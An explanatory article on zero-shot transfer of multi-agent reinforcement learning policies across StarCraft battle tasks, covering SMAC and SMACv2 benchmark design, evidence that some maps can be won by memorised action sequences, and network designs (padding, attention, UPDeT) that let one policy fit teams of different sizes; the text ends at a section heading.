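# Zero-shot transfer of multi-agent policies to unseen StarCraft tasks: what makes a new task close to the training tasks

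## StarCraft combat tasks and the meaning of zero-shot transfer

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), researchers use trial, error and reward to train several software agents to act together. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an agent's next action from what it has observed. Much of this research uses small battles in StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game. A task is a battle defined by the units on each side, their starting positions, the map and the reward. Researchers have mostly trained and tested each policy on the same task. In zero-shot transfer, they test the policy on tasks it was not trained on, without further training.

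Results vary widely across new battles. In *DLM*, Zhang, Cheng and He (2026) tested a single policy on eleven unseen battles. The policy won almost every game between two teams of eight marines, but 58 per cent of games between two randomly assembled teams of five.

Most of the battles come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) as a common test for the field. A full game of StarCraft involves gathering resources, constructing buildings and fighting, but SMAC keeps only the fighting. In each of its 14 battles, a separate learning agent controls each allied unit, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy with a fixed script.

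### One battle, step by step

In the 5m_vs_6m battle, five allied marines face six enemy marines, which the built-in AI orders to attack at the start. Each allied marine observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of every unit within a radius of nine. It observes nothing beyond that radius, so it cannot distinguish a dead teammate from a distant one.

Each marine has twelve possible actions. It can move north, south, east or west, stop, or attack one of the six enemies by number, and a dead marine can only take an empty action. A marine can attack an enemy only when that enemy is within a radius of six. Since units see further than they can shoot, they have to move before they can fight. Medivacs, which are healing units, choose a teammate to heal instead of an enemy to attack. The number of actions grows with the number of enemies, from 7 in the smallest SMAC battle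 to 70 in the largest, which is one reason a policy built for one battle may not even run in another.

All five marines act at once, the game moves forward one step, and the team receives a single shared reward. This repeats until one side is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. Allied units do nothing without an instruction. In the ordinary game, an idle unit returns fire when attacked, but SMAC disables this behavior. WhiRL's *SMAC*, the software page of the laboratory that maintains the benchmark, says new maps should use the same passive units.

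The default reward is "shaped", meaning that the team is rewarded for progress as well as for winning. The team gets points equal to the damage it deals, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, and the software scales the total to a maximum of about 20. Before scaling, killing all six enemies in 5m_vs_6m adds 60 points, compared with 200 for winning. Killing thirty enemies adds 300, so the same rule gives winning a different weight in different battles.

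Researchers usually report the win rate, the share of test episodes in which the allied team destroys the enemy within the time limit. It gives no credit for partial success, so a team that kills five of the six marines and then dies gets a zero for the episode, despite having collected a good deal of reward. The win rate is also noisy. Samvelyan and colleagues ran 32 test episodes at a time, which gives a standard error of about nine percentage points for a policy that truly wins half its games. Comparisons between papers also need some care, because WhiRL warns that results do not always carry over from one version of StarCraft II to another.

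### Map names, units and tactics

Most map names abbreviate the two armies. Each number is a unit count, and the letter after it stands for the unit type. The allied team comes before "vs" and the enemy team after it. A name without "vs" describes both sides, so 2s3z has two stalkers and three zealots on each. StarCraft II has three races, and units of different races never share a team. The rest of this section refers to nine unit types.

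| Unit | Race | In map names | How it fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine | Terran | m | Light infantry, shoots from a distance |
| Marauder | Terran | MMM maps | Sturdier infantry, shoots from a distance |
| Medivac | Terran | MMM maps | Heals teammates, cannot attack |
| Stalker | Protoss | s | Shoots from a distance |
| Zealot | Protoss | z | Fights at close quarters, strong against stalkers |
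| Colossus | Protoss | c | Large walker, hits several units at once |
| Zergling | Zerg | zg | Small and fast, fights at close quarters in swarms |
| Hydralisk | Zerg | h | Shoots from a distance |
| Baneling | Zerg | bane | Runs at its target and explodes |

A few task names don't list the units involved. In MMM2, one medivac, two marauders and seven marines fight one medivac, three marauders and eight marines. In corridor, six zealots face 24 zerglings and have to block a narrow passage to avoid being surrounded. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor benchmark to fix SMAC's predictability. It draws unit types and starting positions at random for every episode, so a name such as protoss_5_vs_5 gives only the race and the counts.

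Focus fire is one of two tactics that come up throughout this research. Allied units attack one enemy together until it dies, then turn to the next. A badly wounded marine shoots as hard as a healthy one, so damage that would kill one enemy doesn't reduce incoming fire if it is spread over six. Good focus fire also avoids overkill, which is damage beyond what a kill needs. Samvelyan and colleagues measured how well the tactic works by itself, using a hand-written rule that sends the whole team against the nearest enemy. The rule was nearly enough in some battles and of little use in others, winning 90 per cent of games on 2s3z, 42 per cent on 3s5z, 12 per cent on 10m_vs_11m and none on 5m_vs_6m.

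The other tactic is kiting, in which a unit retreats so that the enemy chases it, and shoots while keeping enough distance to take little damage. The battle 3s_vs_5z depends on kiting because zealots beat stalkers in a straight fight. The three stalkers can win only by leading the five zealots around the map and killing them one after another, which takes at least a hundred steps. Samvelyan and colleagues found that agents needed a network with memory to learn this well, though they could learn the easier 3s5z without one.

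### The formal model

The standard description of such a team task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Samvelyan and colleagues write it as a list of eight items, G = ⟨S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states, where a state is the full situation on the map.
- U is the set of actions open to one agent.
- P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the actions of all agents.
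- r is the reward, which the whole team shares.
- Z is the set of possible observations, and O is the function that determines what each agent observes in a given state.
- n is the number of agents.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

Each agent chooses its action based on its own history of observations and actions. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t. Samvelyan and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. This discounting is part of what makes 3s_vs_5z hard to learn.

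A different battle is a different Dec-POMDP because at least one of the listed components changes. Adding an ally increases n, and adding an enemy adds to the actions in U. Replacing a marine with a zealot changes P, because the same order now has different effects.

Most methods for SMAC use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm may use the histories of all agents and the full state of the map, including things that no unit can observe, such as how soon a teammate can fire again. During a test, each agent has only its own history. This scheme suits problems where researchers train in a simulator and then deploy agents that cannot share everything. It also avoids the need for a single controller, which for the five marines of 5m_vs_6m would have to choose among up to 12⁵, or 248,832, joint actions at every step. Some work on transfer relaxes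 the restriction to each agent's own history. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) uses policies in which the agents choose in turn and each choice depends on the ones before it, so the agents coordinate with information that a strictly decentralised team would lack.

### What counts as zero-shot

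Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a strict definition. Researchers fix a set of training tasks and a set of test tasks, produce a policy from the first set alone, and score it by its expected return on the second. They may not train on the test tasks or use any data from them. Kirk and colleagues cover only single agents, but Hidaoui and colleagues write the same objective for teams:

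J(π) = average of Jₖ(π) over the held-out tasks k

Here π is the one policy learned from the training tasks, and Jₖ(π) is the return that it can expect in task k.

The definition allows a policy to adapt within a single episode. A policy with memory may retreat if the first exchange of fire indicates that the enemy is stronger than usual, as long as nothing carries over to the next episode. The ban on data also applies to choosing which version of a policy to test. Training usually produces many saved versions, and a researcher who picks the one that scores best on the held-out battle has used data from that battle.

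The definition of zero-shot transfer is the same whether agents learn by playing or from recordings. In offline multi-task learning, one policy learns from recorded play of several tasks. *Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) requires that policy to work on unseen tasks "without additional interaction". The paper contrasts this with fine-tuning, where a policy trained on one task continues training on the new one. Fine-tuning still needs resource-intensive play in the new battle, which researchers often hope to avoid.

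Several studies with "transfer" or "unseen tasks" in their descriptions train agents further on the new task. *ASALT* (2026) reports transfer from 3m to 8m, and from 3m to the much harder 3s5z_vs_3s6z, as curves of win rate against the number of steps played. *Variational Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery* (2024) extracts skills from recordings of some battles and then uses them in fresh online training on others. Such experiments measure how quickly agents learn a new battle after learning from earlier ones. A policy could lose every game before training on the new battle and still do very well by that measure, so these results are not evidence about how close two tasks are for zero-shot transfer.

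*Few is More* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes zero-shot transfer to new tasks from ad hoc teamwork. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to cooperate on a familiar task with partners the algorithm doesn't control. In the transfer discussed here, the algorithm controls the whole team and the task is new.

### Six ways for a task to be new

The simplest change is a unit count between those in training, which Kirk and colleagues call interpolation. Hidaoui and colleagues trained on five marine battles (3m, 5m_vs_6m, 6m, 7m_vs_8m and 10m) in SMAX, a fast, simplified imitation of SMAC that does not run the StarCraft II engine. Their held-out tasks included 4m, which falls between 3m and 6m.

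In extrapolation tasks, the number of units is outside the range seen in training. For example, Wang and colleagues trained agents on battles of three marines against three, then tested them with twelve on each side.

The balance of forces can change while the allied team stays the same. A policy trained on 10m has the same ten allies in 10m_vs_12m but faces two more enemies. The policies of Hidaoui and colleagues had never trained with a deficit of two marines, but they had trained on the same ratio of enemies to allies, 1.2 to 1, in 5m_vs_6m. Even with a single unit type, two reasonable measures of similarity, the difference in numbers and the ratio, can therefore give different answers about whether a new task is close to the training tasks.

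When a task has several unit types, the mixture can be new even if each type is familiar. For example, a policy trained on 2s3z and 3s5z has only seen teams with more zealots than stalkers. If it is then tested on teams of four stalkers and one zealot, it has fewer zealots to hold the front line than it ever had in training.

A task with an unseen unit type is further from the training tasks. In 1c3s5z, the same policy has to control a colossus and fight another, but its training included no colossi.

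Finally, a new task can keep the same armies but change their starting positions. SMACv2 has two kinds of opening: in "reflect", the two teams start as mirror images on opposite sides of the map, and in "surround", the allies start in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals. A policy trained only on mirrored openings would have learned to fight enemies that come from one direction.

Published test tasks often combine several of these changes. In 13m_vs_15m, both the count and the balance differ from all five training battles in SMAX. Going from 3m to 3s5z_vs_3s6z brings more units, an outnumbered team and two unseen unit types at once, so we could not tell from a low win rate which change caused it.

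A policy does not always transfer better to a battle with fewer units. Wang and colleagues trained an existing method on a battle with ten agents and found that it did poorly with fewer, although the smaller battles looked easier. Zhang and colleagues tested four policies with three stalkers against either three or four zealots, and all four won less often against three. The training battles included three stalkers against five zealots, so the harder new battle, against four, was also closer to training, at least by unit count. Zhang and colleagues suggest that policies transfer better to tasks closer to the training data, but they give no measure of closeness for checking this.

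## What SMAC and SMACv2 test about generalisation

In SMAC, training and testing use the same battle. In SMACv2, the test battles differ from the training battles in their details, but the same random process generates both. Neither benchmark holds out a whole task in standard use, so researchers studying zero-shot transfer have to choose which tasks to train on and which to hold out for testing.

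### SMAC trains and tests on one battle

Each SMAC battle has fixed units, which start every episode in the same places. Samvelyan and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps and tested the agents on the same map, without letting them try random actions. Under the benchmark's guidelines, researchers should not change the map files, the time limits or the difficulty of the built-in AI. This keeps scores comparable, but it rules out adding a unit to test whether the policy still works.

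For each map, Samvelyan and colleagues reported the highest median win rate from any test round in the last 250,000 training steps. Scoring a held-out battle this way would break the zero-shot rule against using test results to choose a policy.

If a battle always starts the same way and each action always has the same effect, a team can also win by memorising one good sequence of actions and replaying it, without observing anything. Ellis and colleagues tested how close SMAC comes to this.

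### Winning without observing the battle

An open-loop policy chooses actions from only the timestep and the agent's identity number, while a normal, closed-loop policy also uses the agent's observations. Ellis and colleagues trained both kinds with two standard algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO. QMIX estimates the future reward expected from each agent's actions and combines these estimates into a value for the team. MAPPO adjusts the policy directly, using a second network that takes in the full state of the map and estimates how well the team is doing. The open-loop versions still had access to the full state during training, but not during tests.

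Open-loop MAPPO did as well as normal MAPPO on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane, a battle between two identical teams of 20 zerglings and four banelings. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m it was well behind the normal version but still won often. It learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, where two colossi face 64 zerglings, yet open-loop QMIX did well there and on MMM2. Neither algorithm found a good open-loop policy for four maps:

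- 3s5z_vs_3s6z
- corridor
- 6h_vs_8z, in which six hydralisks face eight zealots
- 5m_vs_6m

These four failures don't prove that the maps require observation. MAPPO failed just as completely on 2c_vs_64zg, but QMIX learned to win there, so these maps may also have winning sequences that neither algorithm found.

The successes also need a caveat, because the open-loop agents still received some information about the battle. At each step, SMAC gives each agent a list of the actions it may take, and the open-loop agents kept this list. If it includes an attack on enemy 3, then enemy 3 is alive and within range. This helps, but it is not enough to win when battles vary. An open-loop version of MAPPO failed on every SMACv2 map that Ellis and colleagues tried.

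Given this experiment, a high win rate on a map like 3s5z is weak evidence that a policy has learned a skill it can use on other maps. The policy may have learned to finish off wounded enemies wherever they are, or it may have learned that agent 4 should attack enemy 2 at step 15. Either would win on 3s5z, but only the first is likely to work in a new battle.

### Predicting value from the timestep

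Ellis and colleagues also measured how much a trained policy's value estimates depend on what is happening in the battle. They trained three QMIX policies on each map and recorded 8,192 games from each policy for training and 4,096 for evaluation. They then trained a new network to predict the policy's team values from the same games with some information hidden. With everything hidden, the network could still track the timestep.

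The table gives the prediction error as a percentage of the average team value. The predictions are imperfect even with nothing hidden, so the last column is the fairest comparison between battles. That column comes from unrounded figures.

| Battle | Everything hidden | Nothing hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27m_vs_30m | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 6.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| corridor | 7.8 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
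| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8.7 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 7.2 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 12 | 5.2 | 7 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 21 | 14 | 7.3 |
| SMACv2, five Protoss units a side | 17.9 | 6.0 | 11.9 |
| SMACv2, five Terran units a side | 24.3 | 9.5 | 14.8 |
| SMACv2, five Zerg units a side | 33 | 15.7 | 17.6 |

On most SMAC maps, the timestep alone predicted the team's value to within about 10 per cent. Even on 3s_vs_5z, where the stalkers have to kite for most of the battle, the error was only 3.7 per cent with everything else hidden. Hiding the same information raised the error more on all three SMACv2 maps than on any SMAC map. Enemy health was the most useful single feature on SMACv2. In the Protoss battle, hiding it raised the error from 6.0 to 8.2 per cent, whereas hiding teammates' health raised it to only 6.4 per cent.

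However, a low error does not mean that agents can win without observations. The error on corridor is low, but neither open-loop policy could win there, while open-loop QMIX did well on 2c_vs_64zg, where the difference is larger. The error is probably low because the recordings come from trained policies, whose games on a fixed map all go much the same way, so the timestep roughly indicates how far the battle has got and how much reward is left. Choosing the right action may depend on much smaller differences in value, which an error of 8 per cent could hide. The experiment is therefore better evidence that SMAC games are repetitive than that agents can play them without observations.

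### What SMACv2 randomises

SMACv2 keeps the number of units fixed and draws their types with set probabilities. Every race has two common types and one rare type:

| Race | Probability 0.45 each | Probability 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Terran | Marine, marauder | Medivac |
| Protoss | Stalker, zealot | Colossus |
| Zerg | Zergling, hydralisk | Baneling |

The rare unit types would distort the game if they were common. Medivacs can't attack, and colossi are so strong that a battle with many of them is decided by which side uses them best. With many banelings, agents learned to spread out and hide in corners, where they could win if the enemy banelings exploded.

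Each race has five battle sizes: 5 against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11 and 20 against 23. When the numbers are equal, both teams have the same mix of unit types. When the allies are outnumbered, the enemy has a copy of the allied team plus extra units drawn with the same probabilities. This matching limits the battles a policy sees in training. For example, an all-stalker team in protoss_5_vs_5 always faces five stalkers, so training never includes a battle like 3s_vs_5z, where stalkers have to run from zealots.

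Starting positions also vary, both between mirrored and surrounded openings and within mirrored ones, where the software places each ally at random on its side of the map.

SMACv2 also corrects units' attack ranges. In SMAC, all units have the same attack range, so a zealot can target a distant enemy but then has to walk over to hit it. SMACv2 uses the ranges from the real game, with a minimum of 2 because attacking is otherwise too hard for melee units.

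Both benchmarks use the built-in AI as the opponent, so neither tests a policy against unfamiliar enemy behaviour. SMAC-Hard, a separate benchmark, mixes several scripted opponents. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) uses it alongside SMACv2 for this variety in opponents.

### Why SMACv2 is harder

Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO and QPLEX on SMACv2 for ten million steps, with three runs each. IPPO is a version of MAPPO that doesn't use the full state, and QPLEX is a relative of QMIX. Win rates were roughly even on maps with equal numbers and very low when the allies were outnumbered, especially at 20 against 23. Zerg battles were the hardest. Adding units to both sides barely changed the difficulty. QMIX generally did best, although MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training ended.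 MAPPO and IPPO scored almost the same, so seeing the full state during training helped little.

The SMACv2 paper then removed one source of variety at a time from the five-unit battles and retrained MAPPO. With fixed starting positions, MAPPO won close to 100 per cent of games. Battles with only mirrored starting positions were about as hard as battles with only surrounded ones, and mixing the two made them no harder. Restoring SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges made the game only slightly easier.

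The evidence on unit types is harder to interpret. Battles with a single unit type were often much easier than mixed ones, and Ellis and colleagues concluded that generalising across types is a significant part of the challenge. But they also found that melee units can exploit the built-in AI's aggressive chasing of allied units more easily than ranged units can. An all-zealot battle may therefore be easy because zealots are melee units, rather than because the team lacks variety. The near-perfect scores with fixed starting positions also suggest that mixed teams are manageable when units start in familiar places.

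A network without memory did clearly worse than one with it, but still learned reasonable policies. Ellis and colleagues took this to mean that the main difficulty is handling many different battles, and that hidden information matters less.

### Extended partial observability

Hidden information requires teamwork when one agent sees something that a teammate needs and cannot work out alone. This is rare in SMAC. The armies start close together and units see further than they shoot, so an agent can simply advance and attack whatever it sees.

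Ellis and colleagues therefore added a variant of SMACv2 called the extended partial observability challenge, or EPO. The first agent to spot an enemy observes it normally. Each of the other agents gets a random draw that succeeds with probability p. If the draw fails, that agent cannot observe the enemy for the rest of the episode, even at close range. If the first spotter dies, the next agent to have the enemy in sight takes its place, and the software draws again for the others. The recommended setting is p = 0, in which only one agent at a time can observe each enemy.

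EPO also removes the list of permitted actions, which would reveal which enemies are within range. An agent that attempts an impossible attack does nothing for that step. Each map has six allies against five enemies, because in even battles the agents struggled so much with basic problems that their choice of target made little difference.

At p = 1, where every agent can observe every enemy in sight, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps. At p = 0 they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and they did little better at p = 0.5.

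EPO makes the task harder, but it doesn't make the test battles any less like the training battles, because it changes the observation function O of the Dec-POMDP in both training and testing. A researcher could turn it into a transfer test by training agents at p = 1 and testing them at p = 0.

Partial observability also lowers performance in ordinary SMACv2, by an amount that depends on the algorithm. In *HiComm*, Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026) trained MAPPO on battles between teams of five Protoss units. Agents with only their own observations earned an average reward of 14.8, compared with 17.4 for agents that also received everything their teammates observed. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a similar sharing scheme. After three million steps of training, agents using it won only 17 per cent of Protoss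 games, compared with 48 per cent for plain QMIX and 56 per cent for QMIX agents given the full state of the map. The extra information is useful, but some algorithms have trouble learning from so much input.

### New draws from the same distribution

Ellis and colleagues write that SMACv2 requires agents to generalise to "previously unseen settings", and that the unit probabilities "are the same at test time and train time". Both statements are correct, because each test episode is a new draw from the same distribution as the training episodes.

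We can check how new the teams are by counting them. With three unit types, a team of n units has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 possible compositions. This gives 21 for five units, 66 for ten and 231 for twenty. Some are far more common than others. The probability of a team with a and b units of the common types and c of the rare type is:

P(a, b, c) = n! / (a! b! c!) × 0.45ᵃ × 0.45ᵇ × 0.10ᶜ

A Protoss team of five has no colossus in 59 per cent of episodes and exactly one colossus in 33 per cent. The chance of five colossi is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

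If an average episode lasts 100 steps, a run of ten million steps contains 100,000 episodes. A composition with probability P then appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − P)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The sum of these probabilities over all compositions is the expected number of different compositions that appear in training.

| Units per team | Possible compositions | Expected number met in training | Test episodes with a composition not met in training |
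|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 20.6 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 66 | About 56 | About 2 in 100,000 |
| 20 | 231 | About 131 | About 11 in 100,000 |

At twenty units, about a hundred compositions don't appear in training, but they are so rare that they almost never appear in testing either. The result doesn't depend much on episode length. If episodes lasted 400 steps, a ten-unit run would still include about 53 of the 66 compositions, and about one test episode in 10,000 would have a composition that wasn't in training. A Terran team of only medivacs could never attack. If the software rejects such teams, each Terran count falls by one.

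Outnumbered battles have more possible match-ups because the extra enemies also vary. There are 198 when 10 units face 11, and 2,310 when 20 face 23. But training and testing draw these match-ups with the same probabilities.

Starting positions are different, because the software can place units in so many ways that almost every test episode has an opening that did not occur in training. SMACv2 therefore tests generalisation to new positions, and the results with fixed starts show that this is hard. But training episodes test it in the same way, since each also has a new opening. Apart from the effect of the random actions that agents try while learning, the win rate in training should be about the same as in testing. To find out whether a policy has memorised its training battles, a researcher would have to train it on a limited set of openings, perhaps 200, and test it on others.

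### Claims of a train–test shift

SMACv2 varies its battles in the same way in training and testing, although some later papers describe it as a test of distribution shift, meaning that the test episodes follow different probabilities from the training episodes. Bae and colleagues write that its added randomness creates a "train–test distribution shift", and they list unit health and unit counts among the things it randomises. However, their description of the maps gives a single set of probabilities, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, with no separate set for testing, and the number of units is fixed within each scenario they used. The battles do change a great deal from one episode to the next, which prevents agents from memorising a single scenario.

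*Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) makes a milder version of the claim, describing SMACv2 evaluation as requiring generalisation to unseen settings. That is fair if "settings" means particular openings, but a good SMACv2 score does not show that a policy can handle unfamiliar unit counts or unit types.

Offline learning uses similar terms for a different problem. *MASTARS* (2026), a method for generating extra training data from recorded games, includes safeguards against out-of-distribution errors. These errors can occur when a policy or a generated game strays from what the recordings cover, even if the policy trains and plays on the same task.

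### Scores since the benchmarks appeared

The original SMAC scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2019, QMIX won 1 per cent of games on corridor, 3 per cent on 6h_vs_8z and 69 per cent on MMM2. In *MAGIC* (2026), which introduces a training method based on how agents influence one another, QMIX wins 48, 59 and 74 per cent on the same maps, and the new method wins 83, 85 and 87 per cent. QMIX's gains on the first two maps are so large that the early scores clearly depended as much on training as on the difficulty of the battles.

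SMACv2 scores have risen too, but they remain further from the ceiling. These are 2026 results for teams of five:

| Battle | Source | QMIX win rate | New method's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| terran_5_vs_5 | Bae and colleagues | 61.7 | 67.9 |
| protoss_5_vs_5 | Bae and colleagues | 48.4 | 58.0 |
| protoss_5_vs_5 | *MAGIC* | 36.8 | 66.5 |
| zerg_5_vs_5 | Bae and colleagues | 34.8 | 42.2 |

The two QMIX scores for protoss_5_vs_5 differ by almost 12 points, more than Bae and colleagues' new method gained over QMIX on any of the three maps. Small differences between scores from different papers therefore mean little. Bae and colleagues' agents also exchange messages during tests, which strictly decentralised agents could not do.

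Researchers disagree about whether to judge SMACv2 policies by win rate or by return, the total reward in an episode. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a method with a slightly higher return than QMIX but a similar win rate. It argues that return is the better measure because agents learn to maximise it.

Win rate is safer than return for comparing different tasks. *STAIRS-Former* (2026), a study of offline multi-task learning, includes recordings of QMIX policies on several SMACv2 maps. The policy for three Terran units a side won 44 per cent of its games with an average return of 11.6, while the policy for ten Protoss units a side won 42 per cent with an average return of 19.1. Judged by return, the Protoss policy looks much better, although it won slightly less often. One possible reason for its higher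 return is that Protoss shields regenerate, so a team may earn points for damaging the same shield twice.

### Holding out whole tasks

To test a policy on a new distribution, researchers have to keep something out of training. Some train on a few battles with marines, or with stalkers and zealots, and test on battles with different numbers of units. Hidaoui and colleagues did this with marines in SMAX, and other researchers have held out particular team formations. SMACv2 can also support such tests, because researchers can replace its random process with a small piece of code. They could train a policy with the usual 10 per cent of colossi and test it with 50 per cent, or train on teams of five and test on teams of ten.

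These designs can show whether a policy copes with a kind of battle it could not have met in training. But when the held-out task is a fixed SMAC map, the test games provide less evidence than the same number of independent games would, because the battle starts the same way every time and a policy that no longer explores tends to respond the same way. Thirty-two wins out of 32 may be close to one win repeated 32 times. This could help explain why win rates on held-out maps are so often near zero or 100 per cent. A slightly different starting position might reverse the result.

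Repeating the training is more informative than adding test games. *GRASP* (2026), which trains and tests on the same map, reports a win rate of 78 per cent on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, with a standard deviation of 36 points across three training runs. With that much variation, a single policy's score on a held-out map could be badly misleading.

Random openings avoid the problem of repeating one battle, but they make the task itself harder. Zhang and colleagues' policy won 58 per cent of battles with randomly assembled teams of five. The specialists in the table above, which trained directly on random battles of that size, won between 35 and 68 per cent, depending on the race and the method. A score of 58 per cent may therefore be close to what a policy could achieve with training on the task itself, and does not necessarily mean that the task is far from the training tasks.

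## How one policy is made to fit teams of different sizes

Researchers can measure how well a policy plays a held-out battle only if the policy can run there. A policy is compatible with a task if its network can take in the task's observations and choose among the task's actions without being changed. A compatible task may still be far from the training tasks, because closeness depends on how well the policy plays.

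A policy can run in a battle whose rules differ slightly from those it was trained on. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, rebuilt SMAC without the StarCraft II engine. They had to approximate how units move around each other because the game's code is closed, but they copied the format of SMAC's observations and actions exactly, so policies trained in SMAClite run in SMAC unchanged. They found that training in SMAClite raised the policies' returns in SMAC.

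### Why an ordinary network does not fit

An ordinary network takes a fixed number of inputs and produces a fixed number of outputs. This works on any one SMAC map because the observation always has the same length and lists the units in order of ID number, but both the observation and the list of actions change size between maps. The table applies the layout that Michalski and colleagues describe to a single marine in two battles.

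| What the network handles | 3m | 8m_vs_9m |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in which the marine can move | 4 | 4 |
| Enemies, five numbers each | 15 | 45 |
| Teammates, five numbers each | 10 | 35 |
| The marine's own health | 1 | 1 |
| **Length of the observation** | **30** | **85** |
| Moving, stopping and the empty action | 6 | 6 |
| Attacks, one per enemy | 3 | 9 |
| **Length of the action list** | **9** | **15** |

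If the first layer has 64 units, it needs 64 × 30 = 1,920 weights for 3m and 64 × 85 = 5,440 for 8m_vs_9m, so weights saved from one battle don't fit a network built for the other. Cutting the longer observation down to 30 numbers would not help, because numbers in the same position mean different things in the two battles. For example, numbers 20 to 24 describe the first teammate in 3m and the fourth enemy in 8m_vs_9m.

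The number of entries per unit also varies. An enemy takes up five entries in 3m but eight in 2s3z, where shields add one and the two unit types add two. SMAC includes unit types only when a team has more than one type, so a 3s_vs_5z observation doesn't label the enemies as zealots.

The full state, which algorithms such as QMIX use in training, also differs in size from map to map. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists its size as 98 numbers for 5m_vs_6m and 322 for MMM2. This complicates training on several maps at once but not zero-shot tests, which don't use the full state.

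### Padding, masking and shuffling

The simplest solution is to build the network for the largest battle and fill the unused inputs with zeros. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) pads every SMAC map to the size of 27m_vs_30m and notes that the extra entries act as distractors. At that size, the layout above gives each marine 285 inputs and 36 actions, and in 3m, 255 of those inputs would always be zero.

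Padding must be combined with masking, which stops the policy from choosing actions that don't exist in the current battle. Together they let a policy run in any battle up to the maximum size, but some of its outputs may be untrained. A padded policy that trains only on 3m never attacks enemies 4 to 9, so training never adjusts the scores for those attacks. In 8m_vs_9m those attacks are no longer masked, and the policy has to choose among nine attacks when it has meaningful scores for only three.

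Hidaoui and colleagues spread the training across the agent slots by putting present and absent agents in a new random order at every update, so no slot belongs to a particular agent or stays empty throughout training. They fill the inputs of absent agents with zeros and leave those agents out of the training loss. They also give the network no task label, because it would not have learned the label for a new task. However, they shuffle only the agents, so a separate output for attacking a ninth enemy would still need training battles with nine enemies.

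### Attention over any number of units

A more flexible design splits the observation into one short vector per unit and processes every vector with the same weights. Adding an enemy adds a vector but requires no new weights. Most of these designs then combine the vectors with attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind modern language models.

The network multiplies each unit's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the unit a query, a key and a value. It stacks these into Q, K and V, with one row per unit, and computes:

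Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ compares every unit's query with every unit's key. Softmax turns each row of results into positive weights that add up to 1, and each unit's output is the weighted average of all the values, using its row of weights.

Suppose a marine's query gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three enemies. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If each value is the enemy's health, at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the output is 0.37. Adding a fourth enemy with a score of 1 and a health of 0.5 changes the weights to 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20, and the output to 0.40. The output is still one number, computed with the same learned matrices.

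The example also shows why a compatible policy may still behave differently. The weight on the weakest enemy fell from 67 to 53 per cent, although nothing about that enemy changed. With many more enemies than in training, each can get a smaller share of the attention, and later layers can receive averages unlike those in training.

In an early StarCraft experiment, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018) applied attention to regions of the game screen, which is the same size however many marines are on it. They trained a single controller to collect minerals with two marines, then tested it with up to ten. The best attention-based agent generalised better than those without attention, but results varied a great deal between training runs and the advantage shrank in larger networks.

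### Matching each attack to its target

Attention handles inputs of any length, but the network must also output one score for each possible attack. *UPDeT* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) does this for SMAC by pairing each attack with the enemy it targets.

In 3m, UPDeT splits a marine's observation into six vectors: one for the marine, two for its teammates and three for the enemies. A seventh vector carries memory from earlier steps. After two layers of attention, the marine's output gives the values of moving, stopping and doing nothing, and each enemy's output gives the value of attacking that enemy. The network discards the teammates' outputs, because attention has already mixed their information into the other outputs. In 8m_vs_9m, the same weights would process 17 unit vectors and produce nine attack values.

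Matching each enemy with the action of attacking it mattered more than attention alone. When Hu and colleagues scrambled these matches, UPDeT did worse than an ordinary recurrent network. A transformer that merged all its outputs into one vector before choosing an action also did worse than the recurrent network.

Hu and colleagues then trained UPDeT on 3m, 5m and 7m in turn, and recorded its win rate in each new battle before training on it. Its zero-shot win rates were 39 per cent on 5m and 63 per cent on 7m. To move the recurrent network to a new battle, they kept its memory component but had to replace its first and last layers with untrained ones of the right size, so it started without a usable policy. UPDeT also learned the new battles at least ten times faster, although this measures further training rather than zero-shot transfer.

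### MaskMA: 11 training maps and 60 test maps

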